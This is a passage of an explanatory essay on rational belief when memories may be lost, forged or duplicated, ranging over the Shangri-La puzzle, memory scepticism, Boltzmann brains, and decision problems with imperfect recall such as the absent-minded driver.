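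However, a traveller who finds a heads ticket on arrival, and knows how the bookmaker works, can conclude that the coin landed heads and refuse to sell. The bookmaker has to offer every arriving traveller the same bet to avoid revealing the route. Suppose the bet pays x after heads and y after tails, where either may be negative. A traveller whose credence in heads is one half accepts only if x + y is at least zero. The same condition applies to any bet offered before the toss. On the road, travellers know their route and accept only bets that won't lose them money. The total payoff after heads plus the total payoff after tails is therefore at least zero, so the traveller cannot lose money in both cases.

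The bookmaker can guarantee a profit only by using information the traveller has lost about the route, so the betting argument is weak evidence that the traveller's beliefs are irrational. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs distinguishes guaranteed losses that reveal incoherent beliefs from those that reveal self-doubt, and the traveller has good reason for self-doubt.

Hedden rejects all arguments based on bets made at different times. He compares such bets to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each make a sensible choice but end up worse off than if both had chosen differently. Similarly, the traveller on the road and the traveller in Shangri-La can each bet sensibly, given their own beliefs, and together lose money.

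### Relying on present evidence alone

Hedden thinks that what people should believe at a given time depends only on their mental state at that time. Their past beliefs matter only through the effects they have left, and people should treat information about those beliefs as they would information about someone else's.

Part of his argument concerns personal identity. Imagine a machine that scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and creates exact copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original woman. Hedden argues that the copy in Los Angeles can work out what to believe from her evidence without settling that question. Conditionalisation would require an answer first, because it ties a person's beliefs to that same person's earlier ones.

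He replaces conditionalisation with a rule that refers only to the present. If E is all the evidence someone has now, and P is the uniquely rational assignment of probabilities before any evidence, then their confidence in H should be P(H | E). As long as evidence only accumulates, this gives the same results as conditionalisation. The mountain traveller's present evidence consists of an apparent memory of the mountains and knowledge of the guardians' arrangement, so their confidence should be one half. A sea traveller's should also be one half, and that of Talbott's diner should be 10%.

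Sarah Moss reaches the same verdict on Shangri-La in *Updating as Communication* (2012), where she compares memory with testimony from another person. The traveller on the road in effect sends a message to the traveller in Shangri-La, but the guardians make sure it always reads "mountains".

The result depends on what counts as present evidence. According to Timothy Williamson, people's evidence is everything they know, and knowledge is itself a mental state. A mountain traveller who still knows the route would then be in a different mental state from a sea traveller who only seems to remember it. Hedden replies that the mountain traveller loses this knowledge on arrival, because the coin could easily have landed the other way, and the traveller would then have held the same belief and been wrong.

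It is less clear that there is a uniquely rational starting point. Hedden concedes that attempts to define one with a few formal principles have failed, and appeals to broader considerations such as simplicity and explanatory power. If these conflict, he suggests using a set of starting probabilities. This makes no difference in Shangri-La, where the fair coin supplies the probability. But the robot has no comparable basis for assuming that forgers have tampered with 1% of records. If reasonable estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, the probability that the record with the message about the key is true lies between about 2% and 67%.

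Cassell (2025), in *Time-slice epistemology for Bayesians*, argues that the most promising replacements of this kind for conditionalisation fail, and sketches another that combines some of their features. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, rejects the whole approach. If you watch someone put two apples into an empty box and take one out, you should believe that one apple is left, but only because you should still believe what you saw a moment ago. A defender of Hedden's view could reply that this depends on whether you remember what you saw. Schwarz thinks forgetting is a failure of ideal rationality, though limited creatures can't avoid it.

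Schwarz also argues that Hedden and others misunderstand conditionalisation. On this reading, it governs how one state of belief turns into the next, so people don't need access to their old beliefs in order to look them up and revise them. This is a fair reply for an agent whose beliefs develop without interference, but in Shangri-La the guardians interfere with the process itself.

### Revised rules for updating

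Titelbaum keeps the idea that beliefs at different times should fit together, but allows certainties to disappear. In *Unlearning What You Have Learned* (2007), he introduced a rule called Generalized Conditionalization. Write C(j) for everything the agent is certain of at time j. For any two times j and k,

P(j)(H | C(k) − C(j)) = P(k)(H | C(j) − C(k))

The left side adds to the agent's beliefs at j the certainties it has only at k, and the right side adds to its beliefs at k the certainties it has only at j. Both sets of beliefs then rest on the same certainties, so they should agree. If the agent has lost no certainties, there is nothing to add on the right, and the rule reduces to ordinary conditionalisation.

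To apply the rule to the mountain traveller, first compare the arrival with the journey. The traveller has lost the certainty of being on the mountain road, so the rule gives

P(arrival)(heads | mountain road) = P(journey)(heads) = 1

This is correct, but it leaves open how confident the traveller should be about the road. Since the coin toss, the only relevant thing the traveller has become certain of is that they remember mountains, and they would have that memory however the coin landed. Their confidence in heads should therefore be the same as before the toss, one half.

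The rule takes the list of certainties as given. If the traveller were still certain on arrival of having taken the mountain road, the rule would assign that a probability of 1. The rule shows what follows from losing that certainty, but we need a separate argument that the traveller should lose it. *Generalized Conditionalization* (2012), a chapter of Titelbaum's book, treats both memory loss and the threat of it as problems for conditionalisation.

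Titelbaum's framework also yields a version of Reflection for people who forget, and Spohn (2023) proposes adding a backward-looking principle to van Fraassen's. The traveller can satisfy such a principle. If they suppose that their earlier self was certain of the mountains, they should be certain of the mountains too, and likewise for the sea. They consider the two cases equally likely, so their overall confidence in the mountains is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, or one half.

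Christopher Meacham's *Unravelling the Tangled Web* (2010) takes an approach closer to Hedden's. It uses Shangri-La to show that conditionalisation conflicts with the view that only a person's present mental state matters. Meacham's updating rule, hp-conditionalisation, starts from hypothetical priors, the probabilities someone would assign without any evidence. At each moment, the person applies all their present evidence to these priors instead of updating their most recent beliefs. In Shangri-La this gives one half, for the same reason as before. Unlike Hedden's rule, hp-conditionalisation lets people start from different priors.

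Someone who uses this rule after losing their memory still needs their priors. Bradley (2021) similarly recommends going back to one's earlier priors. An agent in Orseau and Ring's model could keep its priors in its code, which the environment cannot change. A human traveller's priors are in the same brain as the memory of the road, so guardians with enough skill could alter both.

### Keeping the certainty

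Someone who thinks that genuine memories preserve knowledge might say that the mountain traveller can stay certain of heads. The sea traveller has no genuine memory of the road, so their confidence in heads would be one half. By the earlier measure, the expected penalty falls to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.125, half that of a traveller whose confidence is always one half. But no traveller can follow this advice deliberately, because it requires different beliefs in the same memory state. Oddly, it also means that before the journey, a traveller who knows the coin is fair can expect an average confidence in heads of 75% on arrival.

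Weatherson defends the idea that memory can preserve past evidence, but doesn't think Hugh should remain certain. In Weatherson's view, a person who knew something keeps it as evidence unless they forget it, receive strong evidence against it, or get a good reason to distrust their memory. Hugh has such a reason, because he would have a false memory if the coin had landed the other way. Weatherson admits to still being puzzled about why doubts about reliability should matter if memory only preserves evidence rather than supplying it.

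Weatherson changes the story to show that a person's evidence includes more than present appearances. The guardians now toss the coin only for travellers who choose Marmite on their toast instead of Vegemite. If such a traveller goes by the sea, the guardians also implant false memories of choosing Vegemite and of always having preferred it. Sati chooses Vegemite and travels by the mountains. Joe chooses Marmite, goes by the sea and has his memory replaced. Both now have the same apparent memories, and when Sati reaches Shangri-La, an attendant tells her about the practice. Weatherson argues that Sati still knows what she chose and which route she took, while Joe should not be very confident of either.

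On a view that relies on apparent memories alone, Sati's confidence should depend on how many travellers choose Marmite. If the share is m, and half of these travellers receive false memories, the probability that a memory of choosing Vegemite is true is

(1 − m) / (1 − m + m/2)

This is about 95% if one traveller in ten chooses Marmite, and about 2% if 99 in 100 do. Weatherson objects to starting with such a calculation. In his view, tampering is improbable because Sati knows her preference, not the other way round. But this is hard to accept when 99 in 100 travellers choose Marmite, since nearly everyone with Sati's apparent memories would then be wrong.

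Schwarz defends keeping earlier beliefs more generally, but makes an exception for some cases of tampering. In one of his examples, a treasure is equally likely to be in a red, green or blue chest. You look in the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you find the treasure, someone puts you overnight into the state you would have been in if that chest had been empty. So on Wednesday you seem to remember two empty chests, wherever the treasure is.

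If only genuine memories count as evidence, your confidence that the treasure is in the blue chest should rise from 1/3 whatever happens, to nearly 1 if it is there and to 1/2 if it is in either of the others. Schwarz considers this unacceptable, because nobody should be able to predict that their confidence will rise. He prefers to give each chest a probability of 1/3 on Wednesday. Since you know your later beliefs won't depend on what you see, you should update as if you were learning nothing. The same reasoning would give the Shangri-La traveller a confidence of 1/2.

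He adds that the method of tampering matters. If someone only implants vivid images of an empty chest, you can dismiss them because you knew they were coming, and keep believing what you saw. Likewise, if the guardians of Shangri-La gave sea travellers images of mountains but left their beliefs about the route alone, both groups could stay certain of their route.

Schwarz's main example of when to keep a belief involves copying instead of tampering. On Monday you start building an exact duplicate of your brain in a vat, and on Friday you switch it on, with the same apparent memories as you. If your present evidence equally supports being the original and being the duplicate, then under Hedden's rule you should be only 50% confident that you are the original. Schwarz argues that you should remain confident that you are the original, because nothing you learned during the week would have made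 you doubt it on Monday.

Otherwise, he says, you could manipulate your own beliefs. Suppose you find a lump in your neck that may be cancer. You could have someone make 100 duplicates of you, all with harmless lumps, and then become about 99% confident that yours is harmless.

A rule that works only from the memory state will make the duplicate as confident as you are. If it assigns confidence c to being the original, your squared error is (1 − c)² and the duplicate's is c². The best value of c is 1/2 if both errors count equally and 1 if only yours counts. The choice therefore depends on whether the rule should also be accurate for someone who merely shares your memories. In Shangri-La there is only one traveller, so any error is theirs whichever way the coin lands.

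## Whether any record of the past can be trusted

Each check so far either compares a record with something else, such as a trusted clock, a stored hash or a witness, or relies on known odds, like those of the coin in Shangri-La. A sceptic can doubt all of these at once. If every trace of the past might be false, inside or outside the agent's memory, nothing is left to compare a record with. Philosophers have debated this possibility for about a century. Physicists face a version of it too, because some theories of the universe seem to imply that most observers with memories like ours have false ones.

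### The world that began five minutes ago

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Bertrand Russell observed that everything that makes up a memory happens in the present. In a passage quoted by Baldwin (2001), he concluded that the world could have begun five minutes ago, complete with people who "remembered" an unreal past. Russell argued that this is logically possible because no event at one time logically guarantees an event at another, but he did not think anyone should believe it.

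If the world began five minutes ago, trees have rings for years in which they never grew, and Rome has the ruins of buildings that nobody built. The robot's record, the hash in its trusted memory and the newspapers that carry its fingerprint all came into existence together, and they all agree. No experiment can distinguish this world from one with a real past, because both were in the same state five minutes ago and have followed the same laws since.

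The earlier argument about two pasts that lead to one memory state also applies to the state of the whole world. If two pasts lead to the same world state, any observation is equally likely under both, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between the two hypotheses don't change.

One could start by assigning low odds to the hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago. AIXI, for example, gives less weight to hypotheses that need longer programs. A program that listed every detail of the world as it was five minutes ago would be enormously long, but a sceptic could write a shorter one by taking the program for the ordinary past and adding an instruction to treat only the last five minutes as real. If this takes 20 extra bits, the hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary past. That disadvantage depends on a preference for short programs, which the sceptic may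 not share.

There are also many such hypotheses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* mentions a world that began six minutes ago and an old world whose inhabitants are new. Defending the ordinary past requires showing that it is better than all of these hypotheses combined. A million versions with 20 extra bits each would have about as much total weight as the ordinary past.

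### Memory's track record

The obvious reason to trust memory, that it has usually been right, is itself something people know only from memory. Suppose the robot's record lists 1,000 checks of old entries, 990 of which found the entry correct. If someone invented the record, they invented those checks too, so the checks can't show that the record is genuine.

Doubts about memory are harder to escape than doubts about the senses, because following any argument requires remembering how it began, while a person can think through an argument about the external world with their eyes shut. According to the philosopher Thomas Senor, every demonstration that memory is reliable is circular.

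The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes a dilemma that arises from accepting the circle. Suppose a source can provide knowledge before anyone knows that it is reliable. The robot could then read "left lamp: lit", accept it, and count this as a case where the record was right. After doing the same with every entry, it would conclude that the record is never wrong, which is far too easy a way to establish reliability. But if a source provides knowledge only to those who already know it is reliable, the robot can never begin to learn from its record.

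In *Forgetting memory skepticism*, Frise and McCain (2020) set out the sceptic's argument step by step. They call memory conditionally reliable if it tends to return true beliefs when given true ones.

1. If someone has an undefeated reason to think that memory is not conditionally reliable, their memory beliefs are unjustified.
2. If there are no non-circular reasons to think that memory is conditionally reliable, they have such a reason.
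3. There are no non-circular reasons.
4. Therefore, no memory belief is justified.

The second step looks doubtful, because having no reason to trust a newspaper is different from having a reason to think it wrong. Someone could stay neutral about whether memory is reliable, though that would be odd when they rely on it all day.

Frise and McCain think it achieves little to object that the sceptic's argument defeats itself. The objection is that the sceptic needs memory to keep the premises in mind, so if the conclusion is true, nobody has a good reason to accept it. They argue that memory could be untrustworthy even if nobody can justifiably believe that it is, and that a flaw in the sceptic's position doesn't give anyone a reason to believe what they remember.

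### Apparent memories as reasons for belief

Many philosophers deny that memory needs a track record before it can justify a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory*, John Pollock holds that anyone who seems to remember something has some justification for believing it, unless they have a reason to doubt it. Michael Huemer similarly holds that seeming to remember can provide a new reason for a belief. The Shangri-La traveller is not a counterexample, because knowing about the guardians gives the traveller a reason for doubt.

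Forgetting raises a problem for this view. Suppose a man decides on a whim that his neighbour is a thief. Years later he has forgotten the whim but seems to remember that his neighbour is a thief. If seeming to remember is enough to justify a belief, forgetting the whim has made his belief more reasonable. Critics sum up this objection as "garbage in, garbage out". Huemer shares the concern, so on his account justification also depends on how the person came to hold the belief.

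A related view, epistemic conservatism, holds that believing something is itself some reason to keep believing it. Matthew McGrath compares such beliefs to defendants, who are innocent until proven guilty. Frise objects with the case of Vic, whom a demon has just created as an exact mental duplicate of Ric. In his first moment, Vic has no past beliefs, so conservatism gives him no justification. A moment later it does, although nothing in his mind has changed. If Russell's hypothesis were true, everyone would have started out in Vic's position.

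The sceptic can reply to all these views that people would have exactly the same apparent memories in an old world and a new one, so the memories are not evidence for one over the other. A defender can concede this and still maintain that people in both worlds believe reasonably, although those in the new world are wrong. This position is coherent, but it takes apparent memory as a starting point, which is the assumption the sceptic questions.

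### Agreement among memories

C. I. Lewis, who in 1946 called philosophers' neglect of the problem "a bit of a scandal", argued that memories support one another when they fit together. He thought agreement could increase whatever justification the memories already had, but could not create it from nothing.

Suppose the robot needs a one-digit door code and finds several independent traces of it, which all give the same digit. Before it looks, every digit is equally likely to be the code, and a mistaken trace is equally likely to give any of the wrong digits. The table shows how likely the digit is to be right, depending on how reliable each trace is.

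| Traces that agree | Each 10% reliable | Each 11% reliable | Each 20% reliable | Each 50% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11% | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 10% | 13% | 56% | 98.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 24% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A trace that is right 10% of the time is no better than a random digit, so agreement between such traces, however many there are, is no evidence that they are right. Erik Olsson objects on this basis that agreement can support a claim only if the traces already have some credibility. Lewis needs them to have very little, since 11% accuracy is enough if there are many traces, but the sceptic does not grant even that.

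The calculation also requires the traces to be independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single event wrote the same random digit in all of them, and that otherwise each is 50% reliable. If three traces agree, there is a 92% chance that the digit is right. If ten agree, the chance is only 18%, because ten traces this unreliable would hardly ever agree unless something had coordinated them. In Russell's new world, one event produced every trace, so we should expect them to agree perfectly. People's reasons for thinking their memories are independent also come from memory.

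### Reliability as the best explanation

Richard Brandt argued in 1955 that only a generally reliable memory could explain why people have so many beliefs about the past that fit together. Critics such as Laurence BonJour and Alvin Plantinga replied that nobody can survey all these beliefs in an instant. Brandt therefore has to rely on memory to establish that the beliefs exist and fit together, before he has shown that memory is reliable.

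In *The Reliability of Memory*, Hasan argues that a person can conclude that their memory is reliable without relying on memory. The argument starts from present experience. The person's apparent memories lead them to expect certain experiences, which they then have, and Hasan argues that reliable memory best explains this. The difficult question is whether the person can compare what they expected with what they experience within a single moment.

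Frise and McCain offer a more limited argument. If memory works well enough to give people beliefs, the simplest explanation is that it passes them on largely unchanged. They compare memory to a refrigerator that has kept a cauliflower cool, which would need some extra mechanism to work only for cauliflower. They acknowledge that their argument does not rule out Russell's hypothesis, because memory might have worked perfectly for five minutes on an initial stock of false beliefs.

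Sven Bernecker instead lowers the standard for knowledge. A table can count as flat even though it is bumpy under a microscope, because bumps that small are irrelevant. Similarly, a person may know that Plato taught Aristotle without being able to rule out that the world is five minutes old. An awkward consequence is that people could know many facts about the past without knowing that the past existed.

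### Ready states and the Past Hypothesis

Footprints on a beach are evidence that someone walked there only if the beach was smooth beforehand. Likewise, the word "lit" in the robot's notebook is evidence about the lamp only if the page was blank until the robot wrote on it. Physicists and philosophers call this earlier condition the ready state. Inferring what happened requires knowing the recording device's state both before and after the event.

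The robot may have another record showing that the page was blank, but that record needed a ready state of its own. In *Time and Chance*, Albert (2000) stops this regress with the Past Hypothesis, the assumption that the universe began in a state of very low entropy.

Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, gives Boltzmann's definition of entropy:

S = k log W

In Boltzmann's formula for entropy, S = k log W, W is the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same on a large scale, and k is a constant. Suppose a box holds 100 gas molecules and we can see only how many are in the left half. There is one way for all 100 to be on the left, but about 10^29 ways to have 50 on each side, so an even split has much higher entropy. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of a closed system typically does not decrease. Molecules that start on the left soon spread out, and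 we never see them gather there again.

In *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025) point out that familiar records, such as footprints and the craters on the moon, all seem to rely on the second law of thermodynamics. They think human memory must too, although nobody knows the details.

The Past Hypothesis, the assumption that the universe began in a low-entropy state, gives a reason to think that footprints did not appear by chance. It does not rule out forgery, because someone who erases an entry and writes another still obeys the second law of thermodynamics. All the forged histories discussed earlier could occur in a universe that began this way.

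### Why the present alone suggests a false past

The basic laws of motion work equally well forwards and backwards in time. In the 1870s, Josef Loschmidt used this to object to Boltzmann's explanation of the second law of thermodynamics, because the same statistics that predict higher entropy in the future also seem to imply higher entropy in the past.

Suppose a box holds 100 molecules, each with a 1% chance of switching sides every second, and we find 70 on the left. In 50 seconds we should expect about 57 there. If the only other thing we know is that the box has been sealed for a very long time, we should also expect that about 57 were on the left 50 seconds ago, because the switching rule is the same in both directions. The 70 is most likely a chance peak. If the box contained a note reading "all 100 started on the left", the same reasoning would suggest that the note was also a product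 of chance.

*A Mechanism for Entanglement?* (2024) explains that one can block this inference by reasoning from a low-entropy beginning instead of from the present state. Boltzmann considered that the universe might have started in a very improbable state, or that it might be infinitely old and mostly in equilibrium, with us living in a region where a rare fluctuation has lowered the entropy. *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020) calls the second possibility the Fluctuation Hypothesis.

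In 1931, Arthur Eddington found the flaw in the idea that the order we see arose as a random fluctuation. Small fluctuations are vastly more common than large ones, so an observer produced by a fluctuation should expect it to be no larger than was needed to produce them. Richard Feynman added that such an observer should find disorder wherever they look for the first time, whereas we keep finding order.

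Taken to its limit, this reasoning leads to the Boltzmann brain, a brain that forms through a chance fluctuation from equilibrium, with false memories and almost nothing around it. Carroll estimates that for a brain with about 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons to form in the thin, cold radiation of the far future, entropy has to fall by about 10^66 in units of Boltzmann's constant, which has a probability of roughly e^(−10^66).

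A universe that lasted only about 10^18 seconds, roughly the present age of ours, would contain practically no such brains. But if it lasted e^(10^122) seconds, it would contain about e^(10^122) of them, compared with at most 10^124 ordinary observers by Carroll's generous estimate. The leading model of cosmology arguably allows the universe to last that long. Whether it produces such fluctuations is disputed, and Carroll thinks it may not.

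### A theory that undermines its own evidence

The simplest argument against a universe full of Boltzmann brains is that we would then probably be such brains, and we are not. Carroll thinks this is too quick, because chance could also have produced our arms, our legs and a telescope that picks up radiation from the Big Bang. Looking through the telescope again a second later doesn't settle the matter, even though a fluctuation should have vanished by then, because most observers in such a universe who remember having just looked again are fluctuations too.

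The simple argument also assumes that we should reason as if we were typical of all observers. James Hartle and Mark Srednicki object to this with an example about Jupiter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a trillion intelligent creatures live in its atmosphere. If they existed, a typical observer in the solar system would live on Jupiter. Reasoning this way, we would lower the probability that they exist to below 1% just because we are human, without looking for them.

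Carroll argues that someone who accepts the theory must conclude that chance probably produced their memories, including everything they remember about physics. They then have no reason to trust the observations and calculations that led them to the theory. Carroll calls such a theory cognitively unstable, a term from Albert, because nobody can both believe it and have good reasons for believing it.

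As Carroll acknowledges, this does not show that the theory is false, so it has the same limitation as the claim that scepticism defeats itself. Carroll recommends giving such theories a starting probability at or near zero, partly on pragmatic grounds. *Realism about the external world* (2026) notes that if the reasoning is right, cosmologists might be able to use it to narrow their models.

In *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (2017), Page argues that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to reject theories in which Boltzmann brains make most observations, and finds it disturbing to need a special principle for this. Adam Elga's *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* (2025) compares the problem to a case of unreliable vision and uses a simple Bayesian model to argue that the threat of instability is an illusion in both cases.

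A Bayesian calculation can indeed be stable when the evidence seems to undermine itself. Suppose the robot reads in its record, "Chance has scrambled this record." Chance has scrambled 1% of records into random letters, and one scrambled record in a million contains that sentence. One true record in a thousand contains it because somebody made a mistake. The odds that chance has scrambled this record are

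(0.01 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.001), or about 1 in 100,000

The robot should conclude that the sentence is false, and thinking longer will not change the answer. But if scrambled records outnumbered true ones by a trillion to one, the odds would be a billion to one against that conclusion. In the cosmological case, Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers by at least as much, and physicists know of this ratio only through records.

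### Which moments to reason from

Wolpert and colleagues first restate the conflict in terms of probability. Let *a* be the hypothesis that our scientific records are reliable and *b* the hypothesis that we are Boltzmann brains. The usual argument implies that P(b | a) is close to 1, because reliable records support the physics that leads to Boltzmann brains. It also implies that P(a | b) is close to 0. By Bayes' rule,

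P(a) / P(b) = P(a | b) / P(b | a)

If P(b | a) is 0.99 and P(a | b) is 0.01, then P(a) can be at most about 1%. Anyone who is confident in scientific records therefore has to reject at least one of those two conditional probabilities. This shows that one argument for Boltzmann brains contradicts itself, but not that we aren't such brains.

They then ask which moments we should take as given. Boltzmann's mathematics describes how entropy is likely to change once we fix its value at certain times, but it does not determine which times to fix. In the next table, the box has 100 molecules on the left at the start and 70 at present, 200 seconds later. The last three columns show how many we should expect on the left using either fact alone or both.

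| Seconds since the start | Using only the present | Using only the start | Using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 51 | 68 | 69 |
| 100 | 53 | 57 | 59 |
| 150 | 57 | 52 | 59 |
| 200 (present) | 70 | 51 | 70 |
| 250 | 57 | 50 | 57 |

The Boltzmann brain hypothesis relies only on the universe's present entropy, so it implies that entropy was higher in the past, while the Past Hypothesis relies only on entropy at the beginning, so it implies a steady rise since then. According to Wolpert and colleagues, both break the Bayesian rule that one should use all the data one considers reliable. We know the present entropy at least as well as the entropy near the Big Bang, which cosmologists infer through a long chain of reasoning.

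Using both rules out the Boltzmann brain hypothesis as they define it, but may not fully restore the second law. In the table, entropy rises at first and then falls just before the present. *Closed Quantum Boltzmann Bridges* (2026) compares this to a Brownian bridge, a random path with both ends fixed. Entropy falls because 70 is far more than we would expect after 200 seconds. If we had found 70 after about 45 seconds, when we would expect it, entropy would have risen throughout. Which pattern fits our universe depends on details that the general argument does not specify.

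The evidence for the low-entropy beginning in this calculation comes from telescopes, photographs and published measurements, all of which exist in the present. Cosmologists who use this evidence must already assume that such records are reliable, and the usual support for that assumption is the second law. Wolpert and colleagues accept that no data can break this circle. They take no side on whether we are Boltzmann brains, and argue that the answer depends on prior assumptions that cannot come from physics.

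They also describe a possibility that Carroll's argument does not cover. Suppose the universe's entropy fell by chance until the year 1000 and has risen ever since. Every experiment in modern science would then have happened as recorded, so the evidence for physics would be sound. But documents that seem to date from before 1000 would describe a past that never occurred. Someone who reasons only from the present has little reason to believe this, because such a fluctuation would be much larger, and therefore much less probable, than one that reached its lowest entropy today.

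## Choosing actions when the memory may be false

An agent that cannot rule out a false memory still has to act. Sometimes it can treat the choice as an ordinary decision under uncertainty. For example, the robot that finds a message about the house key can estimate how likely the message is to be genuine, then weigh the benefit of obeying a genuine message against the harm of obeying a forged one.

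The choice is harder if the same memory state can occur more than once. An environment that controls the memory can return the agent to an earlier memory state many times. The agent then applies the same rule each time, without knowing how many times it has already done so. In Theorem 3 of their memory paper, Orseau and Ring construct an environment where every deterministic agent does badly but an agent that acts at random does well.

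### An environment that defeats every fixed rule

The environment outputs either o0, which carries a reward of 0, or o1, which carries a reward of 1. Each output becomes the agent's entire next memory state.

1. At step 1, the environment outputs o0, whatever the agent does.
2. At step 2, it notes the agent's action, a(2), and outputs o0 again.
3. At every later step, it outputs o0 if the agent repeats a(2), and o1 if the agent does anything else.

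A deterministic agent has o0 in memory at step 2 and chooses a(2). At step 3 its memory is o0 again, so it chooses a(2) again and earns nothing. Its memory remains o0, so it repeats this at every later step. The agent only has to try a different action once, but it cannot tell that it has already tried a(2).

The agent needs a source of chance that its memory state does not determine, such as a coin. A pseudorandom number generator does not help, because it calculates its numbers from a starting value, and an agent with the same memory would start from the same value. More computing power does not help either.

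Now suppose the agent has |A| possible actions and always chooses among them with equal probability. After step 2, it repeats a(2) with probability 1/|A|, so its average reward approaches

1 − 1/|A|

Orseau and Ring give the average as 1/|A|, which appears to be a slip for 1 − 1/|A|. Both formulas give 1/2 with two actions, but with ten actions the construction gives 0.9 instead of 0.1. The correction strengthens the theorem, because a deterministic agent still earns 0.

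The agent can do better than choosing uniformly. A rewarded step leaves o1 in memory, so the agent can tell whether it has just earned a reward. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and the agent takes action 1 with probability 0.01 when its memory is o0 and always when its memory is o1. In 99% of runs, a(2) is 0. The agent then takes about 100 steps on average to try action 1, and earns a reward at every step after that. In the other 1% of runs, it earns a reward about every second step. Its long-run average reward is about 0.995.

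A probability smaller than 0.01 would raise this average further, but a probability of zero would yield nothing, so the environment has no best policy by this measure.

Randomness is useful in Theorem 3 because it replaces a missing memory. With a trusted clock, a deterministic agent could take action 0 at step 2 and action 1 at every later step, and earn a reward at every step from step 3 onwards. The theorem does not show that acting at random is wise in general. If the environment instead rewarded the agent only for repeating a(2), a deterministic agent would average 1 and the uniformly random agent would average 1/|A|.

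### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a smaller problem of the same kind from economics. Someone in a bar is planning the drive home along a motorway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (a payoff of 0), the second leads home (4), and beyond the second there is only a motel (1). The two exits look the same, and on reaching one, the driver cannot remember whether they have already passed the other.

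The driver needs to continue once and then exit, but no fixed plan can achieve this, because the same rule applies at both exits. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is

V(p) = (1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff peaks at 4/3 when p = 2/3, where the slope of this curve, 4 − 6p, is zero. The driver then takes the wrong exit on a third of trips, gets home on two ninths, and sleeps at the motel on four ninths. Even tossing a fair coin at each exit has an expected payoff of 1.25, which beats both fixed plans.

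Piccione and Rubinstein define absentmindedness as the possibility of facing the same choice twice on one path without being able to tell the two occasions apart. They give a proof, which goes back to John Isbell in 1957, that randomising at the moment of choice can beat every fixed plan only in problems of this kind. If each memory state occurs at most once on any path, the expected payoff at that state is a weighted average of the payoffs for the available actions. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the agent loses nothing by always taking the best action. The driver's formula contains p² because the same probability applies at both exits.

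This explains why a clock helps in Theorem 3. If the memory state includes a trustworthy step number, no memory state occurs twice, and in any finite problem some fixed policy does as well as any random one. The proof assumes that payoffs depend only on what the agent does, so an agent may still need to randomise against an environment that runs the agent's policy to predict its actions.

### Planning beforehand and deciding at the exit

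A driver who recalculates at an exit can arrive at a different choice from the one they planned, even though they have no apparent reason to change the plan. They knew all along that they would reach an exit, so reaching one has taught them nothing new.

A driver whose fixed plan is to always continue passes both exits on every trip, so on reaching one they give each a probability of 1/2. Exiting now is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, while continuing is worth 1, so the driver wants to exit. But a driver who always exits can only be at the first exit, where exiting is worth 0.

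The problem remains if the driver can randomise. With p = 2/3, the driver reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. The probability of being at the first is therefore

α = 1 / (1 + p) = 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 3/5

Suppose the driver now reconsiders, and assumes that a new value of p will apply at this exit and any later one. The expected payoff is

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

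This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping p at 2/3. But a driver who switched to 1/3 at the first exit of every trip would average only 1. The belief would also be out of date, because with p = 1/3 the probability of being at the first exit is 3/4. The table compares several choices by their average payoff over whole trips.

| How the driver chooses | Probability of continuing | Average payoff per trip |
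|---|---|---|
| Best fixed plan | 1 | 1 |
| Best random plan, made at the bar | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Reconsidering that plan once | 1/3 | 1 |
| Choice that survives further reconsideration | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Highest expected payoff as averaged over exits | 0.53 | 1.28 |

Piccione and Rubinstein remove the conflict by having the driver choose only the action at the present exit and assume that they will follow the original plan at any other exit. Exiting is then worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plan always passes this test, but they did not think this method was the only reasonable way to decide.

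Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, maintain that there is no paradox or inconsistency, although the considerations at the bar and at the exit differ. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, summarise that argument: a driver at one exit can determine the action only there, and whatever reasoning applies at one exit applies at the other. They reply that this also requires an odd assumption, that the driver should treat the current choice as no evidence of what they will do when identical circumstances arise again.

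Itzhak Gilboa's *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* proposes describing such problems so that no one faces the same choice twice on one path. The driver becomes two agents, either of whom may have to act first. If both behave alike, they arrive at p = 2/3. But Piccione and Rubinstein point out another stable arrangement, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. This gives an average payoff of 2, more than any plan the real driver could follow.

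Wei Dai's online essay, also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*, recommends that the driver remember or recompute the original plan at each exit and carry it out. Dai notes that the one-exit test can reject every available option. If randomising is impossible, a driver who plans to continue would rather exit, and one who plans to exit would rather continue, expecting to exit next time and get home. Yet always continuing is clearly the better of the two plans.

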